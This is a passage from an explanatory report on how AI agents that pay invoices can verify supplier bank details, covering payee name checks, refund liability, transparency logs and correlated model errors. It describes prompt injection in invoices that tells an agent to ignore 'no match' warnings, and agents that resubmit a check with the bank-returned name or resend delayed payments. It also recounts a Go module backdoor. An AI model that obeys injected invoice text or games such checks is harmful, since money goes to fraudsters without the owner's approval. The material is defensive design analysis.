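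| A stranger whose account the fraudster uses, though the invoice still names Harbour Print Ltd | No match | No match |
| Harbour Print Services Ltd, a company the fraudster set up and named on the invoice | Close match or no match | Match |
| Northgate Collections Ltd, which the invoice says now collects the supplier's debts | No match | Match |
| A fraudster who opened an account as Harbour Print Ltd with forged papers | Match | Match |

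The third and fourth rows show why the name has to come from the verified record. A fraudster who supplies both the name and the account number can make sure they match, so a match doesn't show that the account belongs to the intended payee. The debt collection story is especially hard to judge because real companies do sell or assign their invoices, so a change of payee name isn't proof of fraud.

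A match is stronger evidence that an account change is genuine when the name comes from the record rather than the invoice. Suppose, for illustration, that one account change in five is false. Genuine changes match 61% of the time, as in Worldline's figures, and false ones match 5% of the time when the name comes from the record. A match then lowers the chance that the change is false from 20% to 2%. If the name comes from the invoice, the fraudster can make every false change match, so the chance remains 20% or higher after a match.

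The name check does not help with the case in the last row of the table, where the defence is the receiving bank's checks on people who open accounts. The firm's phone call to the supplier would catch this case.

Trading names cause the opposite problem. If Harbour Print were only the trading name of Okafor & Daughters Ltd, its genuine account might never match. The bookkeeper should ask for the exact name on the account during the first verification call and store it in a separate field. The EU rules also allow a bank to check a company by an identifier such as a tax number or LEI instead of its name, if the bank's payment channel supports it. That would avoid the trading-name problem, but the identifier also has to come from the record.

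### What the agent should do with each answer

A name check is a fairly good form of re-querying because the bank that runs the account gives the answer. It can reveal that a supplier has closed an account, which a pin can't. But a "match" doesn't show that the supplier asked for the change, so it shouldn't replace the firm's call to a stored number.

| Answer | Proposed new account | Account already on record |
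|---|---|---|
| Match | The bookkeeper still calls the stored number before the account becomes active | Pay |
| Close match | Hold; on the call, the bookkeeper asks for the exact account name and compares it with the one the bank returned | Pay if the bookkeeper has already accepted that returned name; otherwise hold |
| No match | Hold; accept the account only if the supplier explains the difference on the call and a document from another source supports it | Hold and find out what changed |
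| Unavailable | Try again later; if there is still no answer, rely on the call alone and record that the check gave no evidence | Pay, unless the bank indicates that the account is closed or doesn't exist |

The payment code should apply this table, because a model might be persuaded to disregard a warning. An invoice can include a line saying that the bank's system often shows "no match" for this supplier and that customers should ignore it. That claim is plausible because most mismatches don't involve fraud.

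Close matches carry another risk with agents, because the bank returns the registered name and an agent trying to finish its task may resubmit the request with that name. The second request will match even if the account belongs to someone else. The code should take the name only from the record, treat any returned name as a proposed change, and keep the result of the first check.

If the name check on a new account returns "unavailable", an agent should treat that result as no evidence at all. It shouldn't take the lack of an objection from the bank as permission to pay, because a fraudster may prefer an account at a bank that doesn't take part in the scheme.

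### Two British refund rules, and an agent between them

If the firm has none of these controls, hidden text in the invoice could cause the agent to use the new account and send £640 to a fraudster. British law offers two ways to get the money back, but RUSI argues that this payment may not qualify for either.

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is unauthorised if the payer never consented to it, and the bank has to refund it promptly. But a payer can consent in advance without approving each payment, so the bank can argue that an AI agent's owner consented by telling the agent to pay invoices.

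The other route covers *authorised push payment* (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into making a transfer. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers, charities and microenterprises for most such losses. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the sending bank in most cases refunds up to £85,000 and then recovers half from the receiving bank. The firm in this case is probably small enough to qualify. But the rules define the scam as using dishonest conduct to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived only software.

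Arguably, the fraudster deceived the firm through its agent, much as someone who tampers with a company's accounts deceives whoever relies on them. This seems a fair reading of the rule's purpose, since the firm is in the same position as one whose clerk was deceived. But it stretches the wording, and a firm shouldn't rely on it before a regulator or court has accepted it.

If the agent had prepared the payment and the owner had approved it after reading a false summary, the fraudster would have deceived a person, and the claim would fit the APP rules much better. Human approval could therefore make a refund more likely even when it adds little security. But if the owner had clicked past a clear "no match" warning, the approval could weaken the claim, because banks can refuse to refund customers who were grossly negligent.

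### What did the owner authorise?

Whether the owner authorised the payment depends largely on how they instructed the agent. "Pay our existing suppliers at their verified bank details" gives the agent no permission to use the new account, so the owner has a good argument that the payment was unauthorised. "Pay the invoices that come in" leaves the choice of recipient to the agent, so the bank has the better argument that the owner consented, even though the owner never wanted to pay a fraudster. RUSI says the rules leave unclear which of these a customer consents to when setting up an agent.

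Even the narrow instruction may not settle the matter if the bank saw only a valid login and a payment order. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes the same problem in the United States, where a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised. The signed payment mandates in AP2 are one attempt to give the other parties that information. The bank might also argue that the owner was careless to give the agent a login that could pay anyone.

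Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) recommends turning consent into limits a system can apply, such as approved payees, maximum amounts and an expiry date. A bank login that can pay only saved payees also helps with liability, because if a payment to someone else gets through, the owner can point to a restriction the bank failed to enforce.

Ashfords, a law firm, also advises keeping a record of the instruction, the permissions in force, the information the agent relied on and any warning signs. That record should include the name the code sent for the name check, where the name came from, the bank's answer and the time. If the paying firm can't show that the answer was "match", the bank may say the firm ignored a warning.

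Some cases are harder than the invoice. An agent with approved payees and a £1,000 limit could misread an email and pay a real supplier twice, or pay for goods that the firm is disputing. Ashfords argues that people would be unwilling to trust agents if users bore every such loss, and that the services could become uneconomic if providers bore them all. That is probably right, but a firm can't use it to predict how its bank would handle such a loss now.

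### The EU and US rules

In the EU, who bears the loss often depends on whether the bank ran the check. Article 5c of the Instant Payments Regulation requires the check, and the Euro Banking Association's *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025) outlines the regulation's obligations. If the payer's bank fails to offer the check and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, the bank must refund the payer without delay. If the payee's bank was at fault, it must compensate the payer's bank.

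A bank that performed the check properly isn't liable merely because it followed a wrong IBAN, whether the payer ignored a "no match" or a fraudster supplied a matching name (the worst row of the table above). Saving a few seconds per batch is a poor reason for a business to opt its payment files out of the check, because its bank then hasn't failed to do anything and presumably owes no refund.

US states have adopted the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law, for business wire transfers. Section 4-A-207, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Misdescription of Beneficiary*, covers payment orders whose name and account number identify different people. The receiving bank may rely on the number unless it knows about the conflict, and it doesn't have to check for one.

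Suppose a New York firm wires money to "Harbour Print Ltd" with a fraudster's account number, and the receiving bank credits the fraudster. The result then depends on what the firm's own bank told it:

- If the firm had notice beforehand that banks might pay by number alone, it must bear the cost of the payment. A signed document that includes the notice is enough proof.
- If it had no such notice and can prove that the account holder wasn't entitled to the money, it doesn't have to pay, and its own bank bears the loss.

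Whoever bears the loss has a right to recover the money from the person who received it, but a fraudster will usually have moved the money by then. Banks can put the notice in their account agreements, so most business customers have probably signed an agreement that includes it.

The receiving bank loses its protection if it knows that the name and number conflict, because it has then not validly accepted the order unless the person it paid was entitled to the money. This gives banks a reason not to compare the two. Writing the right name on a wire transfer does little to protect an American firm, so it should focus on verifying the number before paying.

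The section has no separate rule for payments that an agent starts. Digital Transactions, a trade publication, describes a hijacked agent that makes a large transfer the customer never explicitly approved, while the login looks legitimate to the bank. It finds no established framework for dividing the loss between the customer, the agent and the bank.

### What regulators said in 2026

British authorities raised these questions in 2026 but haven't yet answered them. In March the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, said it would consider whether agent payments need new or changed rules. Payment Expert (2026) contrasted this with the FCA's usual preference for applying existing rules. In July the government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) acknowledged that the 2017 regulations predate AI agents and "may not fully facilitate" their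 use. It asked whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating.

The same month, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the FCA, concluded that the overall framework was sound but that accountability becomes harder to trace as systems act more independently. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarises a discussion in which lawyers said there is no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent that isn't a legal person.

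The FCA made the most direct statement in November, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the regulator expects firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It also asks them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities doing so could create. A small business should therefore ask its bank, in writing, whether agents may use the account and how the bank would treat a payment to a fraudster.

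Freshfields suggests that regulators might copy the APP rules, under which the sending and receiving payment firms share the cost. This would be simple for victims and would keep giving receiving banks a reason to close criminals' accounts. But the company that built or ran the deceived agent would not share the cost, even though it may be best placed to make the agent harder to deceive. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) warns more generally of losses falling on users and payment providers while AI developers often escape strict liability.

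British banks may now delay a payment by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect APP fraud and need time to contact the customer. An agent that sees no confirmation might send the payment again, or pay from another account to avoid a late fee. The payment code should instead stop when a payment is delayed and pass the bank's question to the owner.

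## What does a public log of changes add?

When a bank compares the name on account 00-33-44, 87654321 with the name the firm entered, only the firm sees the answer, so Harbour Print never finds out that someone is collecting money in its name. A *transparency log* is a public list of bindings, where the real owner can look for false ones. The log's operator can add entries but can't remove or alter one without leaving evidence.

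Web browsers, messaging apps and programming tools already depend on such logs. Bank accounts don't seem to have one, so for the £640 invoice we can only ask what a log would add.

### How a log proves that nothing has changed

Suppose a log has eight entries, each stating that a particular account belongs to a particular company. Harbour Print's is entry 6. The operator could publish one hash of the whole list, but then anyone who wanted to check entry 6 would have to download the other seven. That is fine for eight entries and hopeless for a billion. A *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree, avoids the problem by hashing in pairs:

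1. Hash each entry, which gives eight hashes.
2. Join each hash to its neighbour and hash the pair, which gives four.
3. Do the same again, which gives two.
4. Hash those two together. The result is called the *root*.

```
                    root
             /                \
         H1234                H5678
        /     \              /     \
     H12       H34        H56       H78
    /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
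   H1   H2   H3   H4    H5   H6   H7   H8
```

The operator signs the root and publishes it. If anyone changes one digit of entry 6, H6 changes, and so do H56, H5678 and the root.

To prove that entry 6 is in the log, the operator sends three hashes: H5, H78 and H1234. The firm's software already has the entry, so it can work out the rest:

```
H6    = hash(entry 6)
H56   = hash(H5, H6)
H5678 = hash(H56, H78)
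root  = hash(H1234, H5678)
```

If the result equals the signed root, entry 6 is in the log. A fraudster who wanted the same proof to work for a different account number would need a second entry with the same hash, and nobody knows how to find one for a sound hash function. (Real logs also put one marker byte in front of entries and another in front of pairs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify this so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.)

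Doubling the log adds one level to the tree, and so one hash to the proof. A log of 2^30 entries, or about 1.07 billion, therefore needs a proof of 30 hashes, which at 32 bytes each is less than a kilobyte.

A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added entries. Say the firm saved the root when the log had six entries. The operator now sends H1234, H56 and H78, and the software does two calculations:

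```
old root = hash(H1234, H56)
new root = hash(H1234, hash(H56, H78))
```

If both results match the signed roots, the first six entries are the same as before. If the operator had altered entry 3 in the meantime, H1234 would have changed, and no single value for it could produce both roots.

### Monitors, witnesses and split views

None of this shows that an entry is true, because a hash tree protects a false account number just as well as a real one. A log therefore needs a *monitor*, a person or program that downloads new entries and looks for any that shouldn't be there. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* compares a log to a shop's security cameras, which record every theft but help catch the thief in time only if someone is watching the screens.

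A dishonest operator could also keep two lists. It shows the firm a list on which the false account belongs to Harbour Print, and it shows Harbour Print a list without that entry. In this *split view*, each list has its own root, so every proof works. The two companies can detect the split by comparing roots, since different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the operator cheated.

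In practice, a firm and its supplier will never compare roots, but an independent party called a *witness* can do it for them. The witness checks each new root against the last one it saw and signs the new root only if the consistency proof is valid. If an agent accepts only roots that several witnesses have signed, the operator can't show the agent a private version of the log without fooling or corrupting those witnesses.

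*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) described its logs as "untrusted" because anyone could compare roots to catch a log showing different versions to different users. Version 2.0 leaves the method of comparison out of scope and acknowledges that, for now, users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates that websites use to prove control of their domains. In 2011 someone hacked the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. The logs were a response to that attack, and browser makers also preferred them to web key pinning when they dropped it. They work like this:

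1. A certificate authority sends a log the details of a certificate it is about to issue.
2. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority puts timestamps from several logs into the certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that doesn't have enough of them.
5. Monitors read the new entries, and the owner of a domain can ask one to send an alert about any certificate for that domain.

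The fourth step gives certificate authorities a strong reason to log every certificate they issue. But the browser accepts the log's promise to add a certificate and usually doesn't wait for the entry to appear, so a false certificate can work before anyone can see it in the log.

The design of these logs is still changing. According to transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs*, newer logs are cheaper to run because they publish their trees in fixed blocks that web servers can store and reuse. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) builds the log into the certificate itself. Its main reason is that logs have to hold more and bigger entries, because certificates are getting shorter lives and signatures that resist quantum computers are large.

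An agent gets less from all this than a browser does, because many of the programming libraries that agents use to fetch pages don't check for the timestamps. A fraudster who owns a lookalike domain can also get an ordinary certificate for it, which the authority will log as usual. An agent can still use the public record for one quick check, and should stop if the first certificate for a supposedly old supplier's domain appeared last week.

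### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that looks up domain names for millions of devices. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said they were internal tests and someone had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla didn't trust Fina by default, but Microsoft did.

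Fina had put the certificates in the public logs. It revoked nine of them on its own, five within 33 minutes of issue and the others after two to six weeks. Three were still valid on 1 September 2025, when someone pointed out the problem on the forum Hacker News. That was 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate, and the oldest of the three had been valid for 99 days.

Cloudflare missed this even though it operates logs itself and runs a monitor that alerts customers to certificates they didn't request. It gives three reasons. Its monitor didn't send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. It had too many legitimate certificates for staff to review the alerts by hand, and it hadn't built good enough filters. And because the alerts were so noisy, it hadn't switched them on for all its own domains. A small company is unlikely to do better by reading a log itself.

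The discovery was also lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most software that connects to 1.1.1.1 doesn't, so unlogged certificates from Fina would have worked just as well with any of that software that trusted Fina.

So a log makes a false binding discoverable and doesn't prevent it. Protection begins when someone who knows the truth looks.

### Key transparency, where a phone does the looking

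Messaging apps have found a better way to monitor changes than relying on a busy employee. The company that runs an encrypted messaging app also distributes its users' public keys. If it gave Alice a false key for Bob, whoever held the matching private key could read the messages she sent him.

Most current defences go back to CONIKS, a design that Melara, Blankstein and colleagues published in 2015. The company puts every user's key in a hash tree and signs a new root at regular intervals. Bob's phone created his key, so it can check that his entry is correct after each update. To deceive Alice, the company has to put the false key in the tree, where Bob's phone will find it, or show her a split view.

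WhatsApp introduced a system of this kind in 2023, and Cloudflare audits the updates to WhatsApp's directory. Apple added one to iMessage, called Contact Key Verification, at the end of the same year. Once users switch it on, their devices compare the keys listed for their account with the keys stored on the devices. The IETF, which writes internet standards, has had a working group on a common protocol since 2023.

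Having Bob's phone check the log removes the weakest part of Certificate Transparency, because Bob doesn't have to remember to check or sort real alerts from noise. It doesn't help if someone takes over Bob's phone number and registers a new phone. The new phone creates a key, the log correctly records it, and the new phone now does the checking. Bob's contacts may see a notice that his key has changed, but they see the same notice whenever a friend buys a new phone.

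Accounting software at a supplier such as Harbour Print already has the supplier's bank account on record. If a public log of bank accounts existed, the software could check the company's entry every hour and alert the owner only if it found an account that wasn't Harbour Print's.

### Go's database, where everyone shares one first value

With trust on first use, each user normally records their own first value, so an attacker can deceive one person without anyone else noticing. The Go programming language addresses this with a shared log called the checksum database. The first time anyone looks up a particular version of a module (a package of reusable code), the database records a hash of that version. Whenever anyone downloads that version later, Go's tools compare the copy with the recorded hash and reject it if it doesn't match.

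An attacker therefore can't slip altered code to a single developer, and an author can't quietly replace a version that people already use. Either would have to fool everyone from the start. But the database doesn't check whether the first copy was safe, and its record of that copy is permanent.

Boychenko (2025), in *Go Supply Chain Attack*, describes an attacker who took advantage of this. BoltDB is a popular database module, on which 8,367 other packages depend. The attacker did the following:

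1. Published a copy under the similar name boltdb-go, with a *backdoor*, meaning hidden code that let the attacker run commands on the user's computer.
2. Had Go's module mirror, the server from which Go's tools normally download code, store version 1.3.1 in November 2021.
3. Changed the label for version 1.3.1 on GitHub so that it pointed to clean code.

After that, anyone who reviewed the code on GitHub found nothing wrong, while Go's tools kept downloading the stored copy with the backdoor. Nobody reported the backdoor for more than three years. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2025), published on 5 February, the day after Boychenko's article, lists every version of the module as affected and none as fixed. It isn't clear how many developers installed it.

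The clean code on GitHub should have had a different hash from the one on record, so comparing the two would have exposed the swap, but apparently nobody did. The log couldn't have detected the basic trick, which was the use of a similar name. The record for boltdb-go was accurate, just as an accurate record for "Harbour Print Services Ltd" wouldn't stop a clerk from confusing it with Harbour Print Ltd.

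Boychenko, who works for the security company Socket, still thinks permanent copies do more good than harm, because they stop an attacker who takes over a legitimate module from replacing versions people already rely on. That seems right for code. A log of bank accounts would also need to let owners cancel an entry by adding a later one, since accounts close and mistakes happen. Nobody should be able to delete an entry, and an agent must always look for the latest one.

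Sharing first values would work well for supplier details. Suppose 30 customers of Harbour Print each send a hash of its account details to a common log. If a fraudster then deceives a new customer with a false first invoice, the hash of the details on it will differ from the other 30. The new customer would learn that something was wrong before paying, which it couldn't do with trust on first use alone.

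### Registries that log agents and their tools

If Harbour Print sends its invoices through an agent, the firm needs a way to tell whether that agent is genuine. Otsuka and colleagues note that neither MCP nor A2A covers identity. The most developed proposal for filling this gap with a log is the Agent Name Service. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) outlined a directory with names modelled on the DNS, and Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) added a transparency log in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*. In November the Linux Foundation (2026) took in the project, with the support of 11 organisations. The specifications are still drafts, but Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* offers a log and a checking tool that developers can run.

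Registration works roughly like this:

1. Harbour Print applies to a registration authority, which checks that the company controls its domain.
2. The authority issues a certificate for a name that includes the agent's version, such as ans://v1.0.0.invoices.harbourprint.example.
3. It records the registration in the log, along with a hash of the agent's description if Harbour Print supplied one.
4. The firm's agent checks the web certificate. For more assurance it also checks a fingerprint in signed DNS records, and for the highest level it checks the log too.

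Courtney and colleagues open with a payment agent that is about to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, which may be a fake on a lookalike domain with a valid certificate. Their log doesn't solve that problem by itself, because a fraudster who controls the lookalike domain can register an agent on it and pass all three checks. The draft has an optional field for the company's Legal Entity Identifier, which would help if someone had verified it. Without a verified identifier, the firm has to know the right domain already, and the best source is the verified record for supplier 114.

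The design helps more when a domain changes hands, which an ordinary pin can't detect. The authority rechecks who controls the domain at every renewal and new version. If it finds that someone else now controls it, it must revoke the old registration and record the revocation in the log, where the firm's agent can see it.

A public log could also improve on pinning the descriptions of an agent's tools, because a pin warns only the user who stored it. The log can hold one hash of a description for everybody, and independent monitors compare it with what the agent now publishes. The monitors are also supposed to notice changed DNS records within 24 hours. They can report a mismatch but can't revoke anything. Courtney and colleagues chose this limit so that a malicious monitor couldn't shut down honest agents.

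The log records the version that the developer declared. If a developer adds malicious code without declaring a new version, the log doesn't change, and the draft lists proof of which code is running as future work. The rules for old versions aren't settled either. In GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale*, a new version triggers immediate revocation of the old one's certificate. In the April 2026 draft, both versions stay active until the owner retires the old one, so an agent could keep dealing with a version that has a known flaw.

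One company may run both the registration authority and the log, in which case it could forge an entry and nobody could contradict it. The draft's main remedy is to publish each root on a separate public ledger, which serves as a witness. The draft also expresses hope for competing operators, but so far there are only competing proposals. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes rival schemes from Verisign, Identity Digital and others, and reports that the IETF held a special session on them in July but has not yet formed a working group. Several of these companies sell or manage domain names and would profit if every agent needed one. A firm shouldn't assume that any one of the registries will last, though the companies' commercial interest is not an argument against the technology.

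### Could bank accounts and phone numbers go in a log?

A log of bank accounts would expose one fraud that defeats the name check, where a fraudster uses forged papers to open an account as Harbour Print Ltd. If banks had to log every new account under the holder's company number, the real Harbour Print would see an account it hadn't opened.

One objection to a public log is privacy, because a list of who banks where would help fraudsters write more convincing invoices. Publishing hashes instead of the details wouldn't be enough to protect them. A British phone number has ten digits after the initial zero, so there are at most 10 billion possibilities, and a computer that tries a billion hashes a second could test them all in ten seconds. Account numbers are easier to guess once the attacker knows the sort code, because eight digits allow only 100 million possibilities.

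Key transparency systems solve the same problem with two tools. The first is a *commitment*, a hash of the value together with a long random number. The operator gives the random number only to people entitled to see the entry, so nobody else can check a guess at the value. The second is a *verifiable random function*, which determines where in the tree an entry goes. Only the operator has the secret key needed to calculate the position, but it can prove to the person asking that the position is correct. An outsider who reads the whole tree sees random-looking values in random-looking places and can't tell whether Harbour Print has an entry.

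With these tools, the firm could submit a company number and the account number from the invoice, and get back a yes or no, a proof, and the date the entry first appeared. The firm would never see accounts it didn't already know about. If a person later had a right to have their data erased, the operator could delete the random number, leaving a meaningless hash in the tree.

If the log hides its entries, strangers can't read through them for signs of fraud. Outside auditors can still check that the operator hasn't rewritten the tree, but only the owner can recognise a false entry. An owner who doesn't check their entries is therefore not protected against false ones.

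The harder problem may be that nobody can make every bank and phone company log changes. A few browser makers could force certificate authorities to log certificates by rejecting any that weren't logged. But thousands of banks issue account numbers, and no single company could block every payment to an unlogged account. In Britain, Pay.UK might be able to require logging from banks that take part in the name check. Phone numbers are harder to log because customers can keep them when they switch phone companies, so the log would have to track those moves. A fraudster could also use an account at a bank that doesn't log changes.

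A smaller log may be more realistic. Courtney and colleagues describe one that only a defined group of partner organisations can read, and a trade association could run a similar one for its members' bank details. Fewer people would see each entry, so members would need to hide less, but an outsider would also be less likely to spot a problem. The members would therefore want at least one witness from outside the group.

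### How long should an agent wait after a change?

If a supplier's entry in such a log changes, the agent should wait before relying on the new value, because the real owner may not have seen it yet. The wait must be long enough for the owner to notice a false entry and get it cancelled. A participant in the Chrome discussion that Palmer started listed the steps for certificates: the monitor must alert the owner, the owner must contact the authority, and the revocation must reach browsers. The table compares the figures for 1.1.1.1 with assumed ones for a supplier whose software checks the log every day.

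| What has to happen | 1.1.1.1 certificates | Assumed for a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The entry becomes public | Usually within 24 hours | 1 day |
| Someone notices it | 99 days, for the oldest one still valid | 1 day |
| The right person reads the report | 30 hours after the first report to Cloudflare | 3 days, to allow for a weekend |
| The cancellation takes effect | 10 to 20 hours | 1 day |

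The supplier's column adds up to six days, so waiting a week would be sensible. Most of the 30 hours in Cloudflare's column passed because staff misjudged two reports sent through the company's official channel. The right team learned of the problem from a public mailing list. After that, Microsoft took about 10 hours to block the certificates, and Fina took about 20 to revoke the last of them.

The week should start when the agent, or a witness it trusts, first sees a signed root that includes the change. The date inside the entry isn't good enough, since the operator could delay publication. *Maximum Merge Delay*, a discussion of the original web standard, notes that the standard is unclear about whether an operator must publish the new root by the deadline or only sign it. The agent has to check again at the end of the week, because otherwise it would miss a cancellation made after its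 first check.

Waiting before acting on a logged change helps only if suppliers watch the log. Suppose one change in five is false, and every supplier that watches the log cancels any false change to its details within a week. If half of all suppliers watch, 11% of the changes that remain after a week are false. If 95% watch, about 1% are false. If none watch, the figure is still 20%, even after a year.

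If Harbour Print doesn't object to an entry, the agent can't tell whether the company checked it or has never heard of the log. A better design would have the supplier's software sign a confirmation of each change with a key it registered earlier. Until suppliers do that, the bookkeeper can get a better answer by calling the stored number for five minutes than the agent can get by watching a log for a week.

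Waiting can also be the wrong choice. When GitHub replaced its exposed key in 2023, a user who waited a week to switch would have kept trusting a key that a thief might hold. If the owner says the old value is no longer safe, the agent should use neither value until someone has confirmed the new one through another channel.

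## When is asking again safer than using the stored value?

Asking again is safer when the stored value is probably out of date and the agent can reach a source that an attacker doesn't control. If the stored value is probably still right, asking again can be riskier, because every query gives an attacker another chance to supply a false answer.

The main advantage of asking again is that it catches details that have been replaced since they were stored. An agent that looks up values as it needs them also has no database to maintain or protect, which suits an agent that deals with a new seller every day.

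Asking again reveals a reassignment only if the source reflects the change. If Harbour Print has given up its landline, its website may list the new number. But if its domain has lapsed and a stranger has bought it, the stranger controls the website, and an agent that checks it again will get whatever details the stranger put there.

### What a false answer costs

As an invented example, say there is a 1% chance that the supplier has closed its account since the last check. A payment to a closed account normally comes back, so using the stored details might cost the firm £10 in staff time, while a payment to a fraudster would cost £640. Looking up the account again and paying the one found is then worthwhile only if the lookup returns a fraudster's account less than once in 6,400 times (0.01 × £10 ÷ £640). Few sources that an agent can search are likely to be that reliable.

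The balance shifts when the old value is itself dangerous, like GitHub's exposed key or a domain that has lapsed.

The agent can keep the stored value and compare the fresh answer with it, paying if they match and holding the payment if they don't. An attacker who controls only the source of the fresh answer can then delay the payment but can't redirect it. This is probably the best use of an unreliable source, though a source that is wrong 1% of the time will also delay one genuine invoice in a hundred.

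### Answers that change before the agent acts

A correct answer can become wrong before the agent uses it. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. Agents are prone to it because the model may take several seconds to produce the next action after the agent reads the answer.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 simulated office, banking and travel tasks that need at least two tool calls. They judged that in 56 of them, something could change between a check and the action that relied on it, though this count doesn't measure successful attacks. Rewriting the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans only reduced their number from 55 to 53. Combining the two tool calls into a single operation cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

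Web pages can change while an agent is reading them. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on such pages. In one test, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost $600 or less. The price rose from $500 to $700 while the model was deciding, and all ten agents bought the ticket anyway. Three of the agents avoided clicking pop-ups that covered the right button, because they identified buttons by the page's code instead of by screen position. This didn't protect them when the button stayed the same but the price next to it changed.

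Warning the model about changing pages made no measurable difference. Software that checked the page for changes immediately before each action blocked all 14 test cases, leaving a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the action. The researchers tested this software on only one of the ten agents. On ordinary websites, it would also stop the agent for harmless changes, such as a new advert.

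The firm's payment code has the same problem over a longer period, because it looks up supplier 114's account when the payment runs. If the owner approves a batch on Friday and the code pays it on Monday, someone who alters the record over the weekend can send the money to an account the owner never saw. The code should save the account number with the approval, compare it with the record on Monday, and hold the payment if they differ.

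### The arithmetic of shared errors

An agent with no stored value has to check a fresh answer by comparing sources with each other. This helps more when the sources are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose the agent needs the phone number of an airline it has never dealt with. It consults three sources and calls only if all three give the same number. Each source is wrong 5% of the time. If they go wrong for separate reasons, the chance that all three are wrong is:

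```
0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%
```

The real risk would be lower still, because three unrelated mistakes would rarely produce the same number. Now add a 2% chance that one poisoned page feeds all three sources:

```
0.02 + (0.98 × 0.000125) = 0.0201, or about 2%
```

The risk is now about 160 times higher, and consulting more sources hardly reduces it.

| Sources that must agree | All wrong, separate errors only | All wrong, with a 2% chance of a shared page |
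|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.0% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 2.0% |

Halving the chance that its sources draw on a shared page would help this agent more than adding seven sources. Each extra source also makes it more likely that at least one is wrong, in which case the agent can't make the call. With three sources, this happens 14% of the time even if their errors are independent.

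### Are two AI systems two sources?

A web search, the AI summary above its results and a chatbot with a search tool may all rely on the same page, so they may not be three independent sources.

Some evidence suggests that these systems usually read different pages. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews and its ordinary results shared about 18% of their sources on average. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compared Google's top ten results with the sites that four AI systems cited for 1,000 queries, such as requests for the best-reviewed airlines, and also found little overlap.

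The same attackers can be behind different pages, as with the ten sources for Google's false Emirates number. Far fewer pages give a particular airline's reservations number than discuss which airline is best, so an attacker's false number has less to compete with. The agent should treat the three systems as one source unless it can trace their answers to pages that different organisations control.

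Models also make the same mistakes when they aren't searching. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The number of independent votes they were worth comes from this formula, where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical):

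```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)
                = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18
```

At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer. People disagree about many of the sentence pairs, so the models may do better on plain facts.

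But the pattern also appears in tests with clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Using stronger models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

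Choosing a checker from another developer seems to help only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims. If the models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between those errors, then:

```
both accept it = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))
```

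When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activity. For two checkers that are each wrong 5% of the time, the formula gives a joint error rate of 2.0% at the higher correlation, 1.5% at the lower one, and 0.25% if the checkers are independent.

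Two models are very unlikely to invent the same phone number by chance, because there are billions of possible numbers rather than the few options in a multiple-choice question. If they agree, they probably both got the number from an existing source, although that could be a scammer's page. Agreement on a domain is weaker evidence, because two models can easily guess the same plausible one, as Unit 42's models did.

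### Looking from several places on the network

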